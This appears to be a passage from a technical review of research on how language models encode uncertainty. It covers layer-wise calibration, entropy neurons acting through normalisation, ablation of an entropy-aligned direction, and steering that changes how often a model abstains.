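A model's output probabilities are often hard to improve on as a measure of its uncertainty. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) had GPT-2 XL supply the last word of 330 English idioms and used the logit lens to track the prediction through all 48 layers. Correct and incorrect completions separated visibly before the last layer, but the final probability of the chosen word alone distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.92. The earlier separation may simply be an intermediate stage in computing that probability.

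*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares a probe of hidden states with other predictors of how sensitive a model is to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a classifier based on the words in the problem, which suggests an internal signal. But it was only 0.033 higher than that of a predictor fitted to output entropy, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. A probe for correctness did about as well, so much of what the original probe detected may have been problem difficulty.

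*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) compares models' uncertainty with people's, including how much people's answers to a question differ. For one Gemma model, a probe's predictions correlated with human disagreement at about 0.6, while the best measure based on the output logits reached 0.32. But the probe was trained on human data, whereas a measure such as entropy has no fitted parameters. A fairer baseline would be a predictor that is also trained on human data and takes the full list of logits as input.

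Even output entropy can be hard to read from a hidden state. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) trains probes to estimate it, using a curved space in which a state's angle or distance indicates its entropy. On held-out mathematics problems, the rank correlation between the probes' estimates and the true entropy ranged from 0.39 to 0.76 across 14 probes. Linear probes may have trouble for the reason seen in Mess3, where entropy was not a linear function of the beliefs.

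### When the layers settle on an answer

If later computation responded to uncertainty, a model might take more layers to settle on an answer when a question is difficult for it. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) looked for this effect with the tuned lens in five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets, treating wrong answers as the uncertain ones.

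In each model, the average probability of the chosen answer rose abruptly at some layer, which was about the same for right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also recorded the layer at which each answer became the top choice and stayed there. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. Of the 85 correlations they list between being wrong and settling late, 81 were positive, but 58 were below 0.3.

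This is evidence against the idea that a model processes uncertain questions very differently, but it is weaker evidence against an uncertainty code. After the sudden rise, wrong answers consistently had lower probability than right ones, so the later intermediate layers carried graded confidence. That confidence could be an early form of the output, since the tuned lens is fitted to the output. Wrong answers are also an imperfect stand-in for uncertainty, because a model that confidently repeats a misconception counts as uncertain and one that guesses correctly counts as certain. These errors would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

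### Temperature and depth

*Beyond Depth Truncation* (Dau, Khuat and Nguyen, 2026) measured calibration at intermediate layers by applying the network's last matrix to their outputs and fitting the temperature that gave the lowest loss. A temperature above 1 means the layer's prediction was overconfident. At a temperature of 1.5, for example, a two-way prediction of 78% should have been 70%.

The main model, Sona, has 543 million parameters. After 16 ordinary layers, it applies two blocks of layers four times each, for a total of eight steps. The fitted temperature stayed between about 1.4 and 1.6 at every depth before the eighth step, then fell to about 1.0. At first sight, this suggests that calibrated uncertainty appears only at the end.

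Dau and colleagues found a different cause by training two copies of the model for another 1,000 steps. One copy always ran to full depth, as before, while the other stopped at a random depth each time.

| Model | Depth during training | Temperature at the shallowest depth | Temperature at full depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sona before extra training | Fixed | 1.47 | 1.02 |
| Sona with 1,000 more steps | Fixed | 1.43 | 1.03 |
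| Sona with 1,000 more steps | Random | 1.07 | 1.03 |

Training at random depths almost removed the overconfidence. Huginn, a larger recurrent model trained at varying depths from the start, needed a temperature between 0.94 and 0.99 at every depth. The sudden fall in Sona thus reflects a last matrix trained only on vectors from full depth, and doesn't show that the earlier vectors lacked information about uncertainty.

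Ordinary transformers also train at a fixed depth, and a similar problem appeared in Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B. On general text, the temperature was 1.91 after four of its 28 layers and 1.03 at the end. But temperature is a small part of the problem in this model. On mathematical text, its perplexity after half the layers was about 13,000, and a new temperature recovered only a few per cent of the increase in loss that truncation caused. The last matrix can't convert vectors from that early in the model into good predictions, though a probe or a tuned lens might still extract a good deal of information from them.

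### Better calibration before the last layer

In some multilingual tests, calibration is best a few layers before the last. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families, mostly instruction-tuned, on multiple-choice questions in many languages. They took the answer from the last layer, then used the logit lens to find the probability each earlier layer gave to that answer.

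For questions in English, the calibration of Llama 3.1 8B improved steadily with depth, and its last layer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05. In most other languages, calibration was best after layer 24 of 32 and then worsened. The table gives averages over 15 languages for this model and for Aya, a model built for multilingual use. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

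| Source of confidence | Llama: ECE | Llama: AUROC | Aya: ECE | Aya: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Last layer with a fitted temperature | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Best single earlier layer | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Average of the better-calibrated layers | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

The AUROC figures matter more here because fitting a temperature changes the confidence values but not their order, and so doesn't affect AUROC. Llama's rise from 0.64 to 0.71 therefore means that an earlier layer separated right answers from wrong ones better than the output probability did. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama, choosing layers separately for each language raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.79. Aya shows no comparable gain, and a more flexible correction of its last layer reduced the ECE to 0.09. Its problem seems to have been overconfidence at the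 output, which can be fixed without extra information.

A low ECE at an earlier layer can also be a coincidence. On mathematics problems in Bengali, Llama was right 18% of the time but had an ECE of 0.69, which implies an average confidence of about 87%. If confidence rises with depth from near zero to 87%, it must pass 18% on the way. The layer where it does will look well calibrated even if it gives much the same confidence to every answer. Zhou and colleagues report an ECE of 0.09 at layer 30 on these problems.

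### Why the layer studies differ

These three studies seem to conflict because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues fitted a separate map for each layer, which corrects much of the mismatch that Dau and colleagues found when using the last matrix unadjusted. Kim and colleagues also compared only the letters of the possible answers, while Dau and colleagues scored predictions over the whole vocabulary.

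Zhou and colleagues suggest that post-training, which is mostly in English, adapts the last layers to English output and makes the model's confidence less reliable in other languages. That would explain why calibration in English improves up to the last layer, and why Qwen3, which was trained on data in 119 languages, had a much smaller gap between English and other languages than Llama did. They didn't compare the same model before and after post-training, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

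The biggest difference between the two studies is the task. Dau and colleagues asked whether a layer's next-token predictions were calibrated, while Zhou and colleagues asked whether a layer's confidence indicated if the last layer's answer was correct. A layer can be overconfident on ordinary text and still give lower probabilities to wrong answers. So the temperature results don't rule out useful uncertainty in late intermediate layers, and the multilingual results don't show that these layers' next-token distributions are calibrated.

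### Ruling out position, difficulty and the input

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses stricter controls than most of these experiments to check whether a probe is only reading a token's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but destroys any other connection between states and labels. If the real probe does no better than these controls, it has found nothing beyond position. The same controls would suit the experiment by Zur and colleagues.

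*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) separates task difficulty from what happens on a particular attempt by requiring its probes to distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task. Recognising difficult tasks doesn't help a probe do this. The same design could test semantic entropy probes by pairing each question with several sets of background documents that support an answer more or less clearly, so that the model's uncertainty would change while the question stayed the same.

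The most obvious missing control is an untrained network, and neither paper lists one among its baselines. Ahdritz and colleagues use a baseline that reads only the initial token vectors, which measures how much can be predicted from the preceding token alone. Zur and colleagues use a second trained model. A network with random weights still mixes information from the whole prompt, so a probe on its activations could learn that certain words go with difficult questions. The comparison would be easy to make, since Ahdritz and colleagues worked partly with Pythia, a family of models with saved checkpoints from throughout training.

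This objection applies less to the logit lens. In an untrained network, the unembedding matrix is random too, so the lens would give meaningless probabilities. If lens readings separate right answers from wrong ones, that must be partly due to training, although the readings may still be an early copy of the output.

### What the softmax leaves out

A single number from the output, such as its entropy or top probability, can miss a great deal that the complete distribution contains. The difference between the log-probabilities of two tokens is

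ln q(y) − ln q(y′) = (u_y − u_y′) · h

where h is the final vector after normalisation. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens supplies far more of these equations than h has entries, so someone who knows the last matrix can normally solve them for h. Any linear probe on the final vector could then be rewritten as a linear probe on the log-probabilities. Information is therefore absent from the full softmax only if it is absent from the final vector, and the way to look for it is to compare the same probe at the last layer and at earlier ones.

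On this test, several of the results provide little evidence about hidden uncertainty. The correlation with human disagreement grew with depth, so the information was probably in the full output distribution even though the simple logit measures did not capture it. The newer semantic entropy probes also did better in later layers. The probe for Llama's future answers had its lowest loss around layers 6 to 10, but the loss stayed low towards the end.

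Other results suggest that some information about uncertainty fades before the output. Ahdritz and colleagues got their best results from middle layers, and Drori's probe did worse at the last layer than just before it. We would expect this if those earlier layers serve later positions, which cannot read the final vector. The multilingual result for Llama also suggests fading, but it compares single confidence values, and a probe fitted to the final vector might do as well as the earlier layers. A lower score at the last layer also shows only that the information is harder to extract there with a linear probe, since it could survive in a nonlinear form.

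## Changing uncertainty signals inside pretrained models

Probes and lenses show what information researchers can extract from a layer. To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal, run the rest of the network and check whether the output changes as predicted. If layer 20 carries the odds of Paris against Brussels, weakening that signal should move the final 70% probability towards 50%, and an equally large edit in an unrelated direction should have much less effect. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may carry the same information elsewhere.

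### Neurons that flatten the softmax

A neuron here is one unit of the feedforward network in a transformer layer. The layer multiplies the neuron's activation by a fixed list of output weights and adds the result to the residual stream. Katz and Belinkov, and later Gurnee and colleagues, found neurons in GPT-2's last layer that had unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Gurnee and colleagues called them entropy neurons because raising their activation changed the entropy of the output. Training penalises large weights, so these weights would probably have shrunk if the neurons did nothing useful.

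Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how entropy neurons operate. The last matrix of GPT-2 Small turns a vector of 768 entries into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues split this matrix into 768 directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the logits. The effect drops almost to zero at around the 755th direction. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these last few directions.

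They still affect the output because of the normalisation step just before the matrix, which (apart from some learned constants) is

LN(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. The divisor grows with the size of the whole vector, including the part the matrix ignores. Suppose the vector has length 20 and an entropy neuron adds a component of length 15 at right angles to it, in an ignored direction. The total length becomes 25, so normalisation shrinks the part that the matrix reads to 80% of its former size. The logit gap between Paris and Brussels falls from 0.85 to 0.68, and Paris falls from 70% to 66%. It remains the most likely token, since every logit gap shrinks by the same factor.

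This is the same as raising the softmax temperature from 1 to 1.25, except that a neuron's activation depends on the text, so the model can flatten some predictions more than others.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the measurement with the divisor frozen at its original value. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the change in loss, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

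*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered output entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model without the normalisation step, disabling them changed neither. This is further evidence that entropy neurons act through normalisation, and it suggests that a model can also set its confidence in other ways.

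The thirtyfold difference between GPT-2 Medium's 3% and 0.1% is less remarkable than it sounds, because a small change in temperature would produce about the same figures. For a well-calibrated model, the loss is lowest at the current temperature, so a small change hardly affects it. In the Paris example, widening the logit gap by 10% lowers entropy by 2.5% but raises the average loss by only 0.12%.

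### Neurons that follow word frequency

A model that knows nothing about the context does best by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in text. Stolfo and colleagues found that when the output of Pythia 410M had higher entropy, it tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies in the model's training data (the correlation between entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output and those frequencies was −0.63).

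They then looked for last-layer neurons that move the output along this line. The relevant direction in the space of logits is

v_i = ln f_i − mean(ln f)

where f_i is the frequency of token i. If "Paris" is ten times as common as "Brussels", adding 0.1 times v to the logits multiplies the odds of Paris by 10^0.1, or 1.26, and raises its probability from 70% to about 75%. Unlike an entropy neuron, a token frequency neuron can therefore change which token comes out on top.

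Stolfo and colleagues disabled neurons while holding the logits constant along v. For five selected neurons, this removed much of their effect on the loss. One of the five unexpectedly suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, even though the output moves closer to the overall token frequencies and becomes less confident when its activation rises. Stolfo and colleagues' explanation is that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur, so moving towards the true frequencies means lowering their probabilities.

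### A late correction or the use of an earlier signal?

One of GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons, number 2378, slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. Training with cross-entropy favors this trade-off. If a model's most confident predictions are right 95% of the time, its average loss on them is 0.24 nats when it gives them 99% probability and 0.20 nats when it gives them 95%.

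Repeated text makes the model especially confident. Stolfo and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens and presented each one twice in a row. During the second copy, GPT-2's loss and entropy fell sharply, as expected, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Limiting neuron 2378 to its average activation from the first copy reduced entropy by up to a further 70%. (Entropy was already low there, so a large percentage may be a small number of nats.)

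The model detects repetition with induction heads, attention units that find the previous occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues disabled three of them, in layers 5 and 6 (the last layer is 11), by forcing them to attend to the first token of the text. Disabling one head noticeably reduced the activity of neuron 2378, and disabling all three brought it close to its level during the first copy. They used other heads from the same layers as controls.

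So a last-layer neuron that sets confidence can depend on a signal from the middle of the network. But this signal seems to indicate that the text is repeating, which isn't a measure of uncertainty. It could simply mark repetition, while the trained weights set the right amount of flattening, as the softmax-only answer allows. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) suggests, based on the connection with induction heads, that entropy neurons may regulate copying from the context, which would make them more specialised than their name implies.

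A simpler possibility is that the neurons respond directly to the prediction, which is nearly finished in the residual stream by the last layer. This would be a smooth correction of the kind that Błasiok and colleagues expect deep networks to learn, and in the last layer it would affect only the next-token prediction. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise treats the work on these neurons as evidence about calibration at the output, not about how a model forms confidence while it answers.

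One could separate these explanations by varying the source of the uncertainty, as Lippl and colleagues recommend. If ambiguous wording and an obscure fact affected the neurons through the same direction in layer 20, an earlier uncertainty code would be the better explanation. If each affected them through a different route, a collection of separate corrections would explain the results better.

Pretraining seems to produce entropy neurons, since they appear in GPT-2 and Pythia, which are base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also found that base and post-trained versions of a model largely share their entropy neurons. The shared neurons usually differed by less than 1% between versions on a measure that combines the size of their output weights with their direct effect on the logits. This measure describes the weights, so post-training could still change when the neurons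 become active.

### Removing an entropy-aligned direction

The small transformers that Agarwal, Dalal and Misra trained on random pairings arranged their attention outputs along a curve in order of entropy. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), the same researchers looked for something similar in pretrained models, including Pythia, Phi-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. They recorded the value vectors (which attention averages) at the last token of each prompt and found the direction along which these vectors varied most. On mixed text, the absolute correlation between position along this direction and next-token entropy was 0.32 in Pythia 410M, 0.34 in Phi-2 and 0.59 in Llama 3.2 1B.

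Agarwal and colleagues used Pythia 410M and an artificial task for their intervention. Each prompt contained up to eight words labelled positive or negative, then a word to classify. They used the labels to calculate the Bayesian posterior for the underlying share of positive labels, and compared its entropy with that of the model's output.

The edit removed one component of each value vector v:

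v′ = v − (v · u) u

where u is a vector of length one along the entropy-aligned direction. As a control, they removed a random direction instead. They tried this at layer 12 and layer 23 separately, and then at five layers at once (8, 12, 16, 20 and 23, the last of which is the model's final layer).

| Measure | Entropy-aligned direction removed at five layers | Random direction removed at five layers |
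|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the direction and output entropy | Fell from 0.27 to 0.07 | Largely unchanged |
| Agreement with the Bayesian posterior | Changed by less than 1% | Improved slightly |

The first row mostly confirms that the edit worked, since the edit deletes the component whose correlation is then measured. The main result is in the second row, and it is null. The single-layer edits also had only modest effects on behaviour, and removing the entropy-aligned direction didn't consistently do more harm than removing a random one. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects the model's inference but doesn't carry it out.

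This is good evidence against one uncertainty code, but weaker evidence that Pythia has none. A correlation of 0.27 means the direction accounted for only about 7% of the variation in entropy. Agarwal and colleagues chose the direction along which the value vectors varied most, and only afterwards checked how well it followed entropy. They also edited only the value vectors, so the residual stream could carry the same information past every edited layer. Ehrlich and colleagues had already found, in much smaller networks, that a belief can be read accurately from a direction that has little influence on the output.

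It is also unclear whether the direction follows the posterior. In Pythia it correlated with the posterior's entropy at about 0.70, but that entropy falls as the number of examples grows, so counting examples would give a similar result. Agarwal and colleagues report that the pattern disappeared when they shuffled the labels among the words, but shuffling doesn't change the number of labels of each kind, which is all their formula for the posterior depends on. So the direction must respond to something else as well, perhaps whether the labels fit the words.

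The paper is also inconsistent about the experiment. One section reports the five-layer edit, but the discussion of limitations leaves such edits for future work, and another passage describes the findings as only correlational. Without an independent replication, the null result deserves some caution.

### Confidence and the decision not to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied when models decline to answer. They edited the residual stream in the middle of the network and found a large effect. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, each converted to multiple choice with four options. They excluded a Llama model from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

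The study had four phases. In phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. Kumaran and colleagues took the probability of the chosen option, corrected it with a fitted temperature, and used the result to measure the model's confidence. In a separate pass, they also asked each model to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 64% to 69%. Confidence from phase 1 predicted these decisions. When confidence was 10 percentage points higher, GPT-4o was about 12 points less likely to abstain. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

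The standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of any alternative: the question's difficulty, features of its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. But some of these alternatives were crude. The wording features captured just 23% of the variation in the sentence embeddings they came from. Confidence alone was also far from a complete explanation, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

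In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma 3 27B's activations. They selected 25 questions on which the model's best answer was much more probable than abstaining and 25 on which the margin was small. The model had answered all 50 correctly and had chosen each option number about equally often in both groups. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a steering vector, which they added to or subtracted from the residual stream on 500 other questions. At its base strength, the vector was 3% as long as the residual stream vector, and they used strengths up to twice that.

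| Steering, averaged over layers 30 to 40 | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Steering had the largest effect at layer 31, well before the output, so later layers evidently respond to the steering direction by degrees. This is the most direct evidence here that later computation in a large model can use a graded signal from an intermediate layer.

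It is less certain what the signal represents. The steering vector comes from the margin between answering and abstaining, so it may partly encode a tendency to choose option 5. Kumaran and colleagues addressed this with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect among its possible routes. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to probability shifting from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

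But Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was more probable than every real answer. A measure of how far steering changed the difference between these probabilities is bound to explain much of the decision, whether the vector changes confidence or just makes option 5 more probable regardless of confidence. A vector built from phase 1, where Gemma could not abstain, would be a better test. If it also changed how often Gemma abstained in phase 2, confidence would be the more convincing explanation.

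In phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, which they varied from 0 to 100%. For GPT-4o, the stated threshold and the phase 1 confidence had similar standardised effects, at 1.03 and 1.09. But GPT-4o abstained much more than instructed. At a confidence of 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma mostly did not follow the original instruction, so they tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

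### Does the output distribution explain abstention?

Kumaran and colleagues argue that abstention depends on more than the output distribution. In all four models, the model's verbal confidence rating helped predict abstention even after they accounted for the fitted probability. The two measures correlated only moderately, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and the rating predicted whether an answer was correct less well than the probability did.

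They also probed Gemma at the last token before the answer in phase 1. A linear probe explained 58% of the variance in the fitted probability and 39% of the variance in the rating, and most of what it captured about each was independent of the other. Probes at the end of the question, before the options appeared, found almost nothing. They infer that both measures partially reflect a richer internal state. This would be consistent with a second-order account, in which confidence depends on a separate evaluation as well as the evidence that produced the answer, but they acknowledge that the results don't establish such an account.

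Much of this also fits a simpler explanation, that the fitted probability and the rating are two noisy measurements of one kind of confidence. Two unreliable thermometers in the same room will each help predict when someone turns on the heating, even though there is only one temperature. The fitted probability is also a single number, for the chosen option, from a prompt that didn't mention abstaining. The complete output distribution contains much more information, so the evidence shows only that this number is an incomplete predictor, not that the whole distribution is.

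The models were also instruction-tuned, and this later training, rather than pretraining with cross-entropy, may have taught them to connect confidence with abstention. Their raw probabilities show signs of it. The temperatures that best corrected them were between 4.1 and 5.1 for three of the models and 29.3 for DeepSeek, whereas a calibrated model would need a temperature of 1. Pretraining could still have supplied the confidence signal, with later training only teaching the models to use it. Repeating the steering experiment on the base version of Gemma, with a few worked examples in place of instructions, would help distinguish these possibilities.

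### Comparing the interventions

The experiments differ in almost every respect that matters here:

| | Entropy neurons | Entropy-aligned direction | Confidence steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-2 Small, a base model | Pythia 410M, a base model | Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned |
| What the researchers changed | The activation of single neurons | One direction in the value vectors | The residual stream, by adding a vector |
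| Where | Last layer | One layer, or five between 8 and 23 | Layers 30 to 40 |
| What the uncertainty was about | The next token | A hidden property of the examples | Whether an answer is right |
| Effect on behaviour | Changed entropy, with little effect on the top token | Almost none | Large change in abstention |

The null result from removing a direction in Pythia doesn't contradict the large effect from adding one in Gemma. An added direction may change behaviour even if the model makes little use of it on ordinary text, whereas removal tests whether the model needs the direction. Kumaran and colleagues could run that test by deleting their steering direction from Gemma and checking whether abstention still followed confidence.

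None of the studies in the table changed a well-validated uncertainty signal in the intermediate layers of a base model and then checked whether its next-token probabilities moved by the right amount. The base-model results concern either the last layer or a direction that barely tracked entropy, and the strong result from intermediate layers comes from a model trained further after pretraining. Ehrlich and colleagues' method of swapping in the activations for another belief would suit the missing experiment, if someone could first find a direction in a pretrained model that encodes the belief.
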